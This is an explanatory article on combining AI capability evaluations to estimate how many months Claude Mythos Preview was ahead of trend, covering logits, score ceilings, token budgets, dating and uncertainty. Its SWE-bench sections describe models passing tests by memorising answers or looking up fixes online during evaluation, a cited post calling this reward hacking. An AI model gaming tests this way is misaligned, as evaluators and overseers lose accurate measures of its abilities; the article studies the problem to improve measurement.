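# Combining AI capability evaluations to estimate how far a model is ahead of trend

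## What it means for a model to be ahead of trend

AI developers and outside testers measure what each new AI model can do. Scores have risen fairly steadily across successive models, so analysts can ask whether a new model scores higher than expected for its release date. They often express the difference in units of time. A model that is "three months ahead of trend" has a score that models would have reached three months later at the earlier pace. Estimating this lead takes several statistical steps, each of which involves choices. When several groups have tested the same model on different tasks, analysts also have to combine their results.

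Estimates of how far a model is ahead of trend can differ widely, as they did for Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic claimed a "leap" in the ability to find and exploit software flaws, and it gave access only to selected organisations, which would use the model for defence. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model on hacking exercises and simulated network attacks, and Microsoft tested it on its own cyber benchmark. Using public results on cyber skills, the May 2026 blog post *How good is Mythos?* put the model 0.75 months ahead of trend, while *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the AI research organisation Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, put it about 7 months ahead.

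### Terms

An evaluation is any test of what an AI model can do. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes one called "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network. It has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

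A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed task set and a numerical score. CyberGym, for instance, has 1,507 tasks. In each, the model receives a description of a known flaw in open-source software and has to reproduce the flaw. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports a score of 0.83 for that model and 0.67 for Opus 4.6.

A frontier model is one that had the highest known score when it was released. On Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, OpenAI's o1 became a frontier model in December 2024 with about 143 points, and OpenAI's o3 replaced it in April 2025 with 147. A trend line is a curve fitted to earlier models' scores and dates, which analysts extend to predict a new model's score. Epoch AI finds that the frontier on its index has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a frontier model released six months after another should score about 7 points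 more.

A success rate cannot keep rising in a straight line, because it cannot exceed 100%. Analysts therefore often convert a success rate p into its logit, ln(p/(1−p)), which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. A rise from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the logit, while a rise from 89% to 99% adds 2.50, because the failure rate falls from 11% to 1%.

The logit does not help once a benchmark is saturated, meaning that scores are so close to the achievable maximum that the benchmark no longer separates strong models. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview ten times on each of 35 challenges from the benchmark Cybench, and the model solved every challenge every time, so a far better model would have got the same score. The achievable maximum can be below 100% because some tasks are faulty. For example, Epoch AI judged that about 5% of CyberGym's task descriptions are too vague to lead a model to the right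 flaw. Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

A bootstrap shows how much a fitted line depends on the particular data behind it. Suppose six earlier models have dated scores. The analyst picks six of these scores at random, with repeats allowed, so some models count more than once and others drop out. The analyst then fits a line to them, reads off the new model's lead, and repeats the whole process, called a draw, a thousand times. If most draws give a lead between one and three months, the estimate is fairly reliable, but if they range from two months behind to nine months ahead, the central estimate is unreliable.

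Another common measure in these debates is the time horizon, the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. AXRP's episode *47* (2026), a podcast interview with David Rein of the evaluation organisation METR, gives the example of a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. This means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long.

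### A higher score, a lead in months and a faster rate

Claims that a model "broke the trend" can refer to any of three quantities, and people slide between them.

The simplest measure of how far a model is ahead of trend is the gap between its score and the score that the trend line gives for its date. The AECI is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, with internal benchmarks added. On the AECI, Mythos Preview is about 5.8 points above a line through eight of Anthropic's frontier models, up to Opus 4.6, and that line rises about 13.6 points a year. These are Anthropic's figures, as quoted in a comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a forecaster's essay about Mythos Preview.

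Months ahead is the time from the model's date to the date when the trend line reaches the model's score, and it is negative for a model that is behind. With a straight line, it is the model's lead in points divided by the line's slope, so 5.8 points at 13.6 points a year is about five months. Unlike points, months seem comparable from one benchmark to the next. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that a small gain in score, anywhere on any benchmark, could correspond to a very large gain in real ability or to almost none. Counting in months avoids having to decide how much ability a point represents, because it measures a lead by the time earlier models took to gain the same number of points. But the result then depends on those earlier models as much as on the new one. If the line were half as steep, the same 5.8 points would be a lead of about ten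 months.

The rate of progress is the slope itself, and a model can be well ahead while the slope stays where it was. Take an invented index on which the best models scored 100, 103, 106 and 109 in months 0, 3, 6 and 9. The line rises one point a month. Here are three ways in which the series might go on:

| Month | Old trend line | Step up, then the old rate | Lone jump | Faster rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
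| 12 | 112 | 115 | 115 | 113.5 |
| 15 | 115 | 118 | 115 | 118 |
| 18 | 118 | 121 | 118 | 122.5 |

After the step up, every model is three months ahead of the old line, but the series still gains one point a month. After the lone jump, later models are back on the old line. Progress speeds up only in the last column, to 1.5 points a month, and the month 12 model there is just a month and a half ahead, half the lead of the month 12 models in the other two columns. By month 15, the step and the faster rate have produced the same score and the same lead. Measuring the rate across the jump alone, from 109 in month 9 to 115 in month 12, gives two points a month, double the old rate, but later models do not sustain that rate.

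Something like the lone jump happened in April 2026. Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview, and the newer model scored only about 1.0 AECI point above the same trend line, which put it less than a month ahead. One model's lead therefore need not carry over to the next release, even at the same company. This is weak evidence that the pace of progress had stayed the same, though, because Opus 4.7 scored below Mythos Preview and so did not move the frontier.

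### Who uses the figures

Models are now routinely compared with a trend. In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on Epoch AI's index, above what an earlier trend would have predicted. Which of the three quantities matters depends on the decision being made.

Anthropic needs to measure the rate of progress because its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules on dangerous capabilities, has a threshold for models that automate AI research. Anthropic describes this threshold as roughly the compression of two years of progress into one. The company compares the slope of the AECI before and after a chosen date, mainly to rule out acceleration caused by AI, which is unlikely if progress has not accelerated at all. The slope bent upward for Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributed the bend to human research and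 concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. It based this conclusion mainly on staff experience of the model in daily work and used the slope as supporting evidence. Anthropic kept a section on the AECI trajectory in its later system card for Claude Opus 5.

Anthropic explained its decision to restrict access to Mythos Preview largely by the cyber skills the model had demonstrated. Those skills don't show that the model was ahead of trend, because a model that is exactly on trend can still be dangerous.

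For people who defend computer systems, months are the natural unit for measuring a model's lead. One question in *How good is Mythos?* is how long it will take until capabilities like those of Mythos are generally available. If the trend among public models holds, a restricted model's lead is a rough guide to how long defenders have to patch their software, so the difference between three weeks and seven months matters in practice.

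Policy analysts and forecasters care more about where the trend is heading. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* urges policymakers to treat the model and the accelerating growth of AI cyber capabilities as a national security risk, and it cites a UK government assessment that these capabilities double every four months. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considers what would follow if Mythos Preview marked a lasting change of pace. When the doubling time for time horizons was cut from three months to one, a published forecasting model predicted an AI able to automate all AI research by about February 2027. With a doubling time of two months, the date moved to August 2027. The essay reasonably concludes that the jump is probably an outlier, but the exercise shows how much a forecast can change when one model's lead is treated as a new rate of progress.

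### Why one evaluation rarely settles the matter

Even a good evaluation usually has too few dated results to show on its own whether a model is ahead of trend. AISI's chart of its harder hacking exercises begins in August 2025, so the trend line before Mythos Preview covers only about eight months of models. *How good is Mythos?* estimates a lead of roughly two months from those exercises, but adds that the data also fit a model exactly on trend or several months ahead. Complete runs of "The Last Ones" provide no trend line at all, because every older model scored zero. Short records also make it hard to tell whether the rate of progress has changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* notes that one of its series, the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML V2, has only about a year of data from before reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer),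 which leaves little statistical power to detect a break in the trend.

The scores are noisy too. Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 2 of 10. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%, so these attempts are too few to rank the two models. The result also depends on how much computation the tester allows. AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit.

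The tasks are also narrow. AISI's hacking exercises test specific skills in isolation, and its simulated networks lack active defenders. Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of "Cooling Tower", a range built around industrial control systems, so its failure there reveals little about its skill with industrial equipment. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration it found is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on actual work inside OpenAI and Google show far weaker performance than benchmark trends imply. If he is right, adding more benchmarks of the same kind will not help, because averaging does not remove an error that they all share.

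Testers also cannot simply build one test that is long, hard and realistic enough. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

### Two routes to one figure

One way to combine evaluations is to fit a trend line to the earlier scores on each one, convert the new model's score into months ahead of that trend, and then pool the months. The result depends on the pooling rule. For example, if three benchmarks put a model 0, 1 and 5 months ahead, the median is 1 month and the mean is 2. *How good is Mythos?* used this method with the median, and describes the exercise as closer to a sanity check than to a formal meta-analysis.

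The other method is to put all the evaluations on one scale first, then measure the lead in months once. Epoch AI does this with item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams. The statistical model estimates a capability for each AI model and a difficulty for each benchmark. This relies on overlap between benchmarks. When the same AI models have taken two benchmarks, their scores show which one is harder. Epoch AI's general index combines 41 benchmarks this way. For Mythos Preview, Epoch AI built a separate index from about fifteen cyber benchmarks, drew a single trend line through the results, and measured the model's lead against it.

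Pooling months requires past scores on every evaluation, so a benchmark that appeared last month, with no scores for older models, contributes nothing, however well it separates the strongest ones. A common scale can include such a benchmark once a few models with scores elsewhere have been tested on it. However, it assumes that one number describes a model's skill across all the tasks, whereas separate trend lines can show that a model is, say, far ahead in writing exploits and ordinary at everything else. A common scale also needs enough overlap between the models and evaluations it connects. Anthropic warns that few evaluations and models connect the internal and external halves of the AECI, and that most of its benchmarks are too easy for Mythos Preview, which leaves wide error bars on that model's score.

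## Choosing results that can be compared

Both methods start from a table of models, dates and scores, and testers should have evaluated all the models in it under the same conditions. If only the new model had favorable conditions, the estimate of its lead will be too large. Even identical conditions can distort the estimate, because some conditions help newer models more than older ones.

### Test conditions

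AISI limited two much older models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, to 10 million tokens per attempt on the range "The Last Ones", instead of the full 100 million. Scores on this range generally rise with the token budget, so mixing budgets distorts the trend line.

If all the older models had too few tokens, the new model's lead looks too large, but if only the oldest did, the lead looks too small. Suppose three models, released three months apart, complete 10, 13 and 16 steps. A line fitted to these results predicts 19 steps for a model released three months later, so a model released then that completes 22 is three months ahead. If a small token budget had held the first model to 7 steps, the line would be steeper and predict 21 steps, and the lead would shrink to about three weeks.

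Epoch AI avoided this problem by keeping only the runs with 100 million tokens. It made an exception for GPT-4o, which had clearly stopped improving well before 10 million. This rule shortens the record because it leaves out Sonnet 3.7.

Giving every model the same small token budget makes scores comparable but can hide part of a new model's lead. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* caps each task at 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time. AISI acknowledges that the cap understates the capabilities of recent models in particular, because they make better use of extra tokens. Without the cap, though, their success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon.

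The effect of the token budget varies by benchmark. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI with unusually large budgets. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, though the size of the gain is uncertain because the test used only 12 problems. The two oldest models levelled off early, while the newer ones generally kept improving. On SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, going from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points. A low token cap would therefore hide more of a new model's lead on FrontierMath than on SWE-bench Pro.

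Models given the same number of tokens can cost different amounts to run. According to *How good is Mythos?*, GPT-5.5 costs about a quarter to a fifth as much per token as Mythos Preview. The two models are roughly level on "The Last Ones" at the same token budget, but the same money would buy four or five times as many tokens from GPT-5.5. Comparing models at equal cost would make an expensive model look less far ahead, and would be more useful for estimating what an attacker with a fixed budget could do.

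Analysts also have to choose between average success on one attempt (pass@1) and success in at least one of k attempts (pass@k). If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has a pass@10 of 97%, and one that succeeds 5% of the time has a pass@10 of 40%. Allowing many attempts reveals rare successes but pushes strong models' scores towards 100%, which hides the differences between them.

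"The Last Ones" shows how much the choice of measure matters even when the runs are the same. Here are three ways to summarise ten attempts by each model:

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed, out of 32 | 16 | 22 |
| Steps completed in the best attempt | 28 | 32 |
| Full completions | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Mythos Preview looks like a break with the past when models are compared by full completions, but like a small improvement when they are compared by their best attempts. The average is the best of the three measures for a trend line because it uses all ten attempts and counts partial progress. The best attempt is also harder to compare across models, because it tends to improve with more tries and AISI gave several older models only five attempts at the full budget.

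Epoch AI used the average on this range, but for its other inputs it used whatever rule the benchmark's owner chose: pass@8 for one of Anthropic's tests, pass@12 and pass@16 for two of OpenAI's. The rule can differ between benchmarks as long as it stays the same within each one. When OpenAI changed the set-up of its hacking exercises between o3 and GPT-5, Epoch AI treated the old and new results as two separate sets.

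Scores from repeated attempts also depend on whether the model gets feedback. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit new answers repeatedly on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The extra submissions raised the success rate by 9 percentage points when the models were not told whether an answer was right, and by 25 when they were.

The remaining condition is the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, tested several models on SWE-bench Pro with one simple scaffold. The results in CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reverse the order of two models:

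| Model | Score with CAIS's common scaffold | Score the developer reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 57.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | 53.4% |

GPT-5.4 scored 54.7% when CAIS ran it with OpenAI's own coding scaffold, so the scaffold explains more than half of the gap between CAIS's score and OpenAI's. Using the same scaffold for every model makes the comparison fairer, though it can understate the ability of a model that works best with its developer's tools. Comparing a new model in a custom scaffold with older ones in a basic scaffold inflates the new model's lead.

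### Score ceilings

When faulty tasks lower the achievable maximum, analysts can correct for this by rescaling. The same formula removes the points that a model would get by guessing:

adjusted score = (score − chance) / (ceiling − chance)

"Chance" is the score from random guessing, and "ceiling" is the highest achievable score. On a test with four options per question, chance is 25%, so if the ceiling is 95%, a score of 60% becomes (60 − 25)/(95 − 25), or 50%.

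A model can't score on CyberGym by random guessing because it has to write code that triggers a flaw. The chance score is therefore zero, and the formula reduces to score divided by ceiling. Epoch AI set the ceiling at 95% because of the vague task descriptions. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* gives Anthropic's scores as 83.1% for Mythos Preview and 66.6% for Opus 4.6. Dividing by 95% raises them to 87.5% and 70.1%, and the gap between the models on the logit scale grows from 0.90 to 1.09. The correction raises high scores most on that scale, so it usually increases the strongest model's lead.

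The size of the increase depends on the ceiling, which nobody knows exactly. With a ceiling of 85%, the same two scores would be 2.49 logits apart. Epoch AI uses 95% but suspects that even this is too high. A model gets no credit on CyberGym for crashing the program through a flaw other than the one described, and the prompt does not make that rule very clear. Epoch AI therefore regards the benchmark as essentially saturated, whereas *How good is Mythos?* treats it as unsaturated and as the strongest evidence against a large jump in cyber skills.

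Revising an older model's score can change the result more than the choice of ceiling does. Epoch AI used 74% for Opus 4.6 on CyberGym instead of 66.6%. With the ceiling at 95%, that change alone cuts the gap to Mythos Preview from 1.09 logits to 0.68. Raising the score of a recent model also raises the value the trend predicts for the new model, which reduces the new model's lead.

ExploitGym needs a much lower ceiling. It has 898 real vulnerabilities, and a model succeeds if it uses one to run code of its choice on the target system. Not all of them allow this, however skilled the attacker. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that perhaps 60% to 70% do, so Epoch AI set the ceiling at 65%, or about 584 vulnerabilities. A model that exploits 292 vulnerabilities has a raw score of 32.5% and an adjusted score of 50%. Epoch AI found that the exact ceiling made little difference to its results,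 provided the ceiling was at least 50%.

### Contamination and the SWE-bench audits

A ceiling correction assumes that models fail the faulty tasks, but a model may pass them if it saw the answers in training, which is called contamination. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects, has both faulty tasks and contamination. The model receives a description of a bug and writes a fix, and hidden tests check the fix.

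OpenAI audited 138 of these problems, which its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that 59.4% of them were faulty. For example, some tests required a particular function name that the problem description didn't mention, and others checked for features it didn't specify. That makes about 82 faulty problems out of 500, so the ceiling is 83.6% if all the others are sound.

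Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it must have passed more than half of the problems that OpenAI had found faulty, as *How good is Mythos?* points out. The post puts the model ten months ahead of trend on this benchmark, its largest lead on any benchmark, partly because the best scores had hardly moved for nearly a year. When a trend line is almost flat, a few extra points correspond to a lead of many months. The ceiling formula can't be applied here because 93.9 divided by 83.6 is 112%, and the logit is undefined above 100%.

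Memorization is one explanation for passing a test that should be nearly impossible. OpenAI probed models from three companies, and for some tasks each could reproduce either the original human fix or exact details of the problem description. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's written reasoning mentioned release notes containing the unusual parameter name the tests required. A model can sometimes guess such a name, so 83.6% isn't a hard limit, but it seems unlikely that a model would guess correctly on about 50 faulty problems.

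Anthropic maintains that memorisation is not the main reason for Mythos Preview's improvement. It had an AI judge estimate the probability that the model had memorised each solution, then removed the problems with high estimates and compared the models on the rest. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, a summary of this part of the system card, the model kept its lead however strictly Anthropic set the filter.

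The weakness of this argument is that the judge can miss memorised answers. *How good is Mythos?* cites a simulation by K. Matthew Dupree in which gains that come entirely from memory look genuine because the judge is imperfect. Suppose two models can both solve the same 400 problems out of 500, and the newer one has also memorised the answers to 60 others. If the judge catches 30 of those, 470 problems remain. The newer model passes 430 of them, or 91%, and the older one passes 400, or 85%. The newer model still leads by six points, entirely because of memorisation. Anthropic's test is therefore only as convincing as its judge, and Anthropic acknowledges that the detection method is imperfect.

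Another reason to doubt the judge is that it gave a higher median probability of memorisation for SWE-bench Pro (42%) than for SWE-bench Verified (35%), although SWE-bench Pro uses software whose licences make it less likely to appear in training data. Either SWE-bench Pro is more contaminated than people thought, or the judge's estimates are unreliable.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, and *How good is Mythos?* relied on it for its largest credible lead, roughly three months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation. Its report, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An AI-assisted review found that 27.4% were broken, and a separate review by software engineers found 34.1%. The company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because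 some models copied solutions from the projects' records, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

The broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro do not cap scores at 70%, and the best models had already reached 80.3%. Some of these tasks have tests so lax that incomplete fixes pass. The engineers identified this as the most common fault, affecting 9.4% of the benchmark. A single ceiling cannot correct for both lax tests, which raise scores, and overly strict tests, which lower them.

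Models can also look up an answer during the test. Jain measured the effect in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* by comparing the usual set-up with one that blocked most internet access and removed the project's later history. Jain works at Cursor, which sells a coding tool and its own models. On SWE-bench Pro, the restrictions lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score from 87.1% to 73.0%, but lowered the older Opus 4.6's by less than a point. On a related benchmark in several programming languages, they reduced Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6 from 14.8 points to 6.0.

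Cursor has a commercial interest in this result because it promotes its own private benchmark. However, its own model lost even more than Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, which makes the finding more credible. Jain's figures show that open access can exaggerate a new model's lead, even when every model has the same access. He did not test Mythos Preview, so the figures are not evidence that its scores depended on looking up fixes. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a set-up that avoids this problem by blocking network access and deleting the history that follows each bug report.

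### Dates

A model can be dated by when its developer first uses it internally, announces it, or releases it to the public. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, an overview based on the system card, Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on February 24, 2026, and announced the model six weeks later. Four weeks after the announcement, the general public still could not use it.

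Dating a new model one month earlier adds a month to its lead if the other models keep their release dates. Dating Mythos Preview from its first internal use instead of its announcement would therefore add about 1.4 months. If analysts dated every model from its first internal use, the trend line would also move earlier. The lead would then grow only if Mythos Preview had been in internal use for longer before its announcement than earlier models were before their release.

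*How good is Mythos?* dated Mythos Preview, which had no general release, by its system card, but dated all other models by their general release. The post warns that this is not a like-for-like comparison. It estimated that Mythos Preview was 0.75 months ahead of trend in cyber skills, so a general release one month after the announcement would have put the model slightly behind. The gap between announcement and release can be longer than that. OpenAI published impressive results for o3 in December 2024 but released it in April 2025, so a lead of about four months on the first date would have vanished by the second.

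A model that its developer withholds from the public therefore looks further ahead than it would if it were dated by the same rule as its competitors. The right date depends on the purpose of the estimate. The date of general release is better for estimating when ordinary attackers will have a capability, while the date of first internal use is better for measuring progress inside AI companies. However, outsiders seldom know when older models were first used internally, so they can't easily draw a consistent trend line from those dates.

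### Selection

Developers choose which of their scores to publish. If a developer leaves out the tests on which its model did badly, an average of the published results makes the model look too good. This is similar to publication bias in meta-analysis. *GardenBench* (2026), a paper that proposes a daily test of AI models, describes selective publication by developers as common. R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) counts 18 benchmarks on which Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with competitors, using only figures that Anthropic supplied. The model led on 17 of them, by a median of 13.1 points.

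Developers can also choose which model to test. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the results for Meta's Llama 4 were "fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. Combining such scores overstates what any one of those models can do. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard, mentions that companies also compare their models with outdated scores from competitors. If analysts copy those scores into their data, the trend line will be too low and the new model will look further ahead than it is.

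These practices do not necessarily inflate a lead over the trend. Older scores mostly came from developers too, and if those developers were just as selective, the trend line is too high by a similar amount. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for signs of selective reporting and of training aimed at particular benchmarks. It estimated models' capabilities once from benchmarks on which leading developers had published results, and again from the other benchmarks. The difference was not statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring, but the first group included every benchmark on which at least one leading developer had ever published a score, so the test could easily miss selective reporting by one company about one model.

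Companies sometimes have good reasons for omitting a result. Anthropic left out the image benchmark MMMU-Pro because many of its images were in the training data, as *Benchmark Contamination* notes, and there was no easy way to build an equivalent test. Other gaps arise because companies report different tests. Anthropic reported Mythos Preview's score on a mathematics competition for school students, while OpenAI reported GPT-5.5's scores on FrontierMath, so *How good is Mythos?* could not compare the two models in mathematics.

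Analysts then make their own selection. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) included a benchmark in one part of its collection only if at least two of five recent release reports from different developers cited it. A rule like this excludes a test that only one developer cites. But it would also exclude private tests such as AISI's if developers did not cite them, and it favours well-known benchmarks, whose answers are more likely to be in the training data.

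Reasonable choices of benchmarks can still change the estimate considerably. Using benchmarks in Epoch AI's index, *How good is Mythos?* estimated that the model's general capability was about one month ahead of trend. Replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro and adding a few other benchmarks raised the estimate to two months. OpenAI's later audit weakens the case for that replacement.

For its general index, Epoch AI keeps a model's highest score on each benchmark across settings, such as how long the model may reason. This shows what the model can do at its best, but a model tested in many settings has more chances of a lucky high score. The rule may therefore slightly favour public models, which anyone can test, over restricted ones.

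Epoch AI also had to decide how to handle results with missing details. A later checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed "Cooling Tower", which no other model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI could not use this result because AISI did not publish the average number of steps, and leaving it out probably makes Epoch AI's estimate of the model's lead too low. But it did include a score of 100% for Mythos Preview on SCONE-Bench, Anthropic's test of attacks on blockchain contracts, based on a remark that the model had exploited every vulnerability tested.

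Finally, AISI published many of its results only as charts, and Epoch AI read the values off them. These readings may be too high or too low, and an error of the same size changes the logit more when the score is near 0% or 100%. Reading 73% as 74% changes the logit by 0.05, while reading 97% as 98% changes it by 0.42.

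## Fitting a trend and converting a score into months

Once the table of models, dates and scores is ready, calculating the lead on a single evaluation takes only a few lines of arithmetic. The last step is to divide by the slope of the trend line, and small changes in that slope can change the estimated lead a lot.

### From a score to months

The analyst takes the frontier scores from before the new model, converts each one to a logit, and fits a straight line:

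logit(p) = a + bt

Here t is the date in months, b is the slope in logits per month, and a is the line's value at month zero. The line reaches the new model's score at the date t* = (logit(new score) − a)/b, and subtracting the model's own date from t* gives the months ahead. The same calculation can be written as:

months ahead = (observed logit − predicted logit) / b

Take an invented benchmark with four frontier scores:

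| Month | Best score | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.8% | −0.95 |
| 3 | 37.7% | −0.50 |
| 6 | 48.7% | −0.05 |
| 9 | 59.8% | 0.40 |

The line rises 0.15 logits a month and predicts a logit of 0.85, or a score of 70%, for month 12. Suppose a new model appears in month 12 and scores 77%, a logit of 1.21. The gap is 0.36 logits, which at 0.15 logits a month puts the model 2.4 months ahead of trend. A straight line through the raw percentages would give 1.9 months.

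The method works only for scores strictly between 0% and 100%, because the logit is infinite at both ends. On Zero Energy, AISI's simulation of a well-defended company network, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while the newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The method can't fit a slope to these scores. A common fix is to add half a success and half a failure to each model's count, but the result then depends on the number of runs. Ten successes in ten runs give a logit of 3.04, and a hundred in a hundred give 5.30. At 0.15 logits a month, that difference equals 15 months, although both models have a perfect record. A measure that still varies among successful runs, such as cost, works better. GPT-6 Astra's median cost per solution on Zero Energy was $429, and GPT-6.2 Astra's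 was $168.

### How the slope changes the answer

If the benchmark in the example had been rising by only 0.03 logits a month and the line still predicted 70%, the same score of 77% would put the new model 12 months ahead instead of 2.4. When the trend is steep, even a large jump in points can mean a small lead or none. Mythos Preview scored 16.5 points more than Opus 4.6 on CyberGym, yet *How good is Mythos?* found it almost exactly on the trend line. On Humanity's Last Exam without web search, the model scored 56.8% against a previous record of 46.4%, and the post estimates that this put it about 1.2 months ahead of trend.

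The post's ten-month lead on SWE-bench Verified comes from the opposite situation, in which a long plateau in scores flattened the trend line. Models were rapidly becoming more useful for real programming during that time, so the plateau probably reflects the benchmark's faulty tests rather than slow progress in coding. Memorisation may also have widened the gap between the model's score and the trend. The ten-month figure is calculated correctly, but it is a poor estimate of how far ahead the model was at programming.

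If a benchmark's slope is much lower than the slopes of other benchmarks that test the same skill, an analyst should check for a ceiling before trusting the conversion to months.

### Time horizons

For time horizons, the usual trend line is exponential, with the horizon doubling at regular intervals. The conversion is:

months ahead = doubling time × log2(observed horizon / predicted horizon)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the two horizons, and multiplying it by the doubling time converts it to months. A model with twice the predicted horizon is one doubling ahead, which is 4 months if horizons double every 4 months and 7 months if they double every 7.

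Because the formula uses a ratio, some large errors cancel. In *extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) put the best models' 50% horizon on cyber tasks at 6 minutes in June 2025, while AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives more than an hour for mid-2025. The two used different tasks and test set-ups, which can easily produce a gap of this size. If a set-up makes every horizon ten times too short, the observed and predicted horizons both shrink tenfold, so the lead stays the same.

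Errors that differ between short and long tasks do not cancel, and the newest models' horizon estimates depend most on the long tasks. AISI has only six cyber tasks of eight hours or more, and few human timings for them. If those six are unusually easy for AI models, the newest models' horizons will be overestimated relative to those of older models, and so will their lead.

### Uncertainty

Converting a score into months means estimating a date from a known score, whereas an ordinary forecast predicts a score from a date. Statisticians call this kind of conversion inverse prediction, or calibration, and its errors behave differently because it involves dividing by the trend's slope.

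In the invented example, a fitted line always passes through the average of the four points, at month 4.5 and a logit of −0.28. If the true slope differs from the estimate, the line pivots around that point, which changes the prediction for month 12 as well as the number of months that each logit is worth:

| Slope (logits a month) | Predicted score in month 12 | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 77% | −0.1 |
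| 0.15 | 70% | 2.4 |
| 0.10 | 62% | 7.4 |
| 0.05 | 52% | 22.2 |

An error of 0.05 in one direction removes the lead, and the same error in the other direction triples it. The interval around a lead is therefore usually lopsided, and it extends further towards large leads when the new score is above the earlier ones. The lead grows without limit as the slope approaches zero.

Fieller's theorem gives a confidence interval for a ratio of two uncertain quantities, such as this one. The interval is finite only if the slope is clearly different from zero. At 95% confidence, the slope must be more than 4.3 times its standard error with four earlier models, or more than 2.3 times with ten.

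Few benchmarks have scores that fit a line as closely as those in the table. Suppose the four scores scatter around the same line with a standard deviation of 0.1 logits, which is about two percentage points near a score of 70%, and the new model's score is equally noisy. Fieller's method then gives a 95% interval from 1.7 months behind trend to 10.9 months ahead, so four scores with this ordinary amount of noise are too few to tell whether the model is on trend or most of a year ahead. If the scatter is 0.24 logits, or about five percentage points, the interval has no upper end.

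*How good is Mythos?* used a bootstrap for each benchmark instead. This captures the lopsidedness without a formula, but it works poorly with very few points. When an analyst resamples four models, about a third of the draws contain only one or two different models, so the slope either cannot be calculated or depends on a single pair. The bootstrap can also understate the uncertainty. The four scores in the first table lie on a straight line, so nearly every draw would give 2.4 months, even though four models are too few to justify that certainty.

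Resampling the earlier scores accounts for the uncertainty in the trend line from having few scores. It doesn't account for a wrong curve, a wrong ceiling, contamination or inconsistent dates, and the post warns that its bands leave out some sources of error. The largest omission is often measurement error in the new model's score. A score of 77% on 100 independent tasks has a standard error of 0.24 logits. At 0.15 logits a month, that is 1.6 months, or two-thirds of the lead in the example. With 1,507 tasks, as in CyberGym, the error would be 0.4 months.

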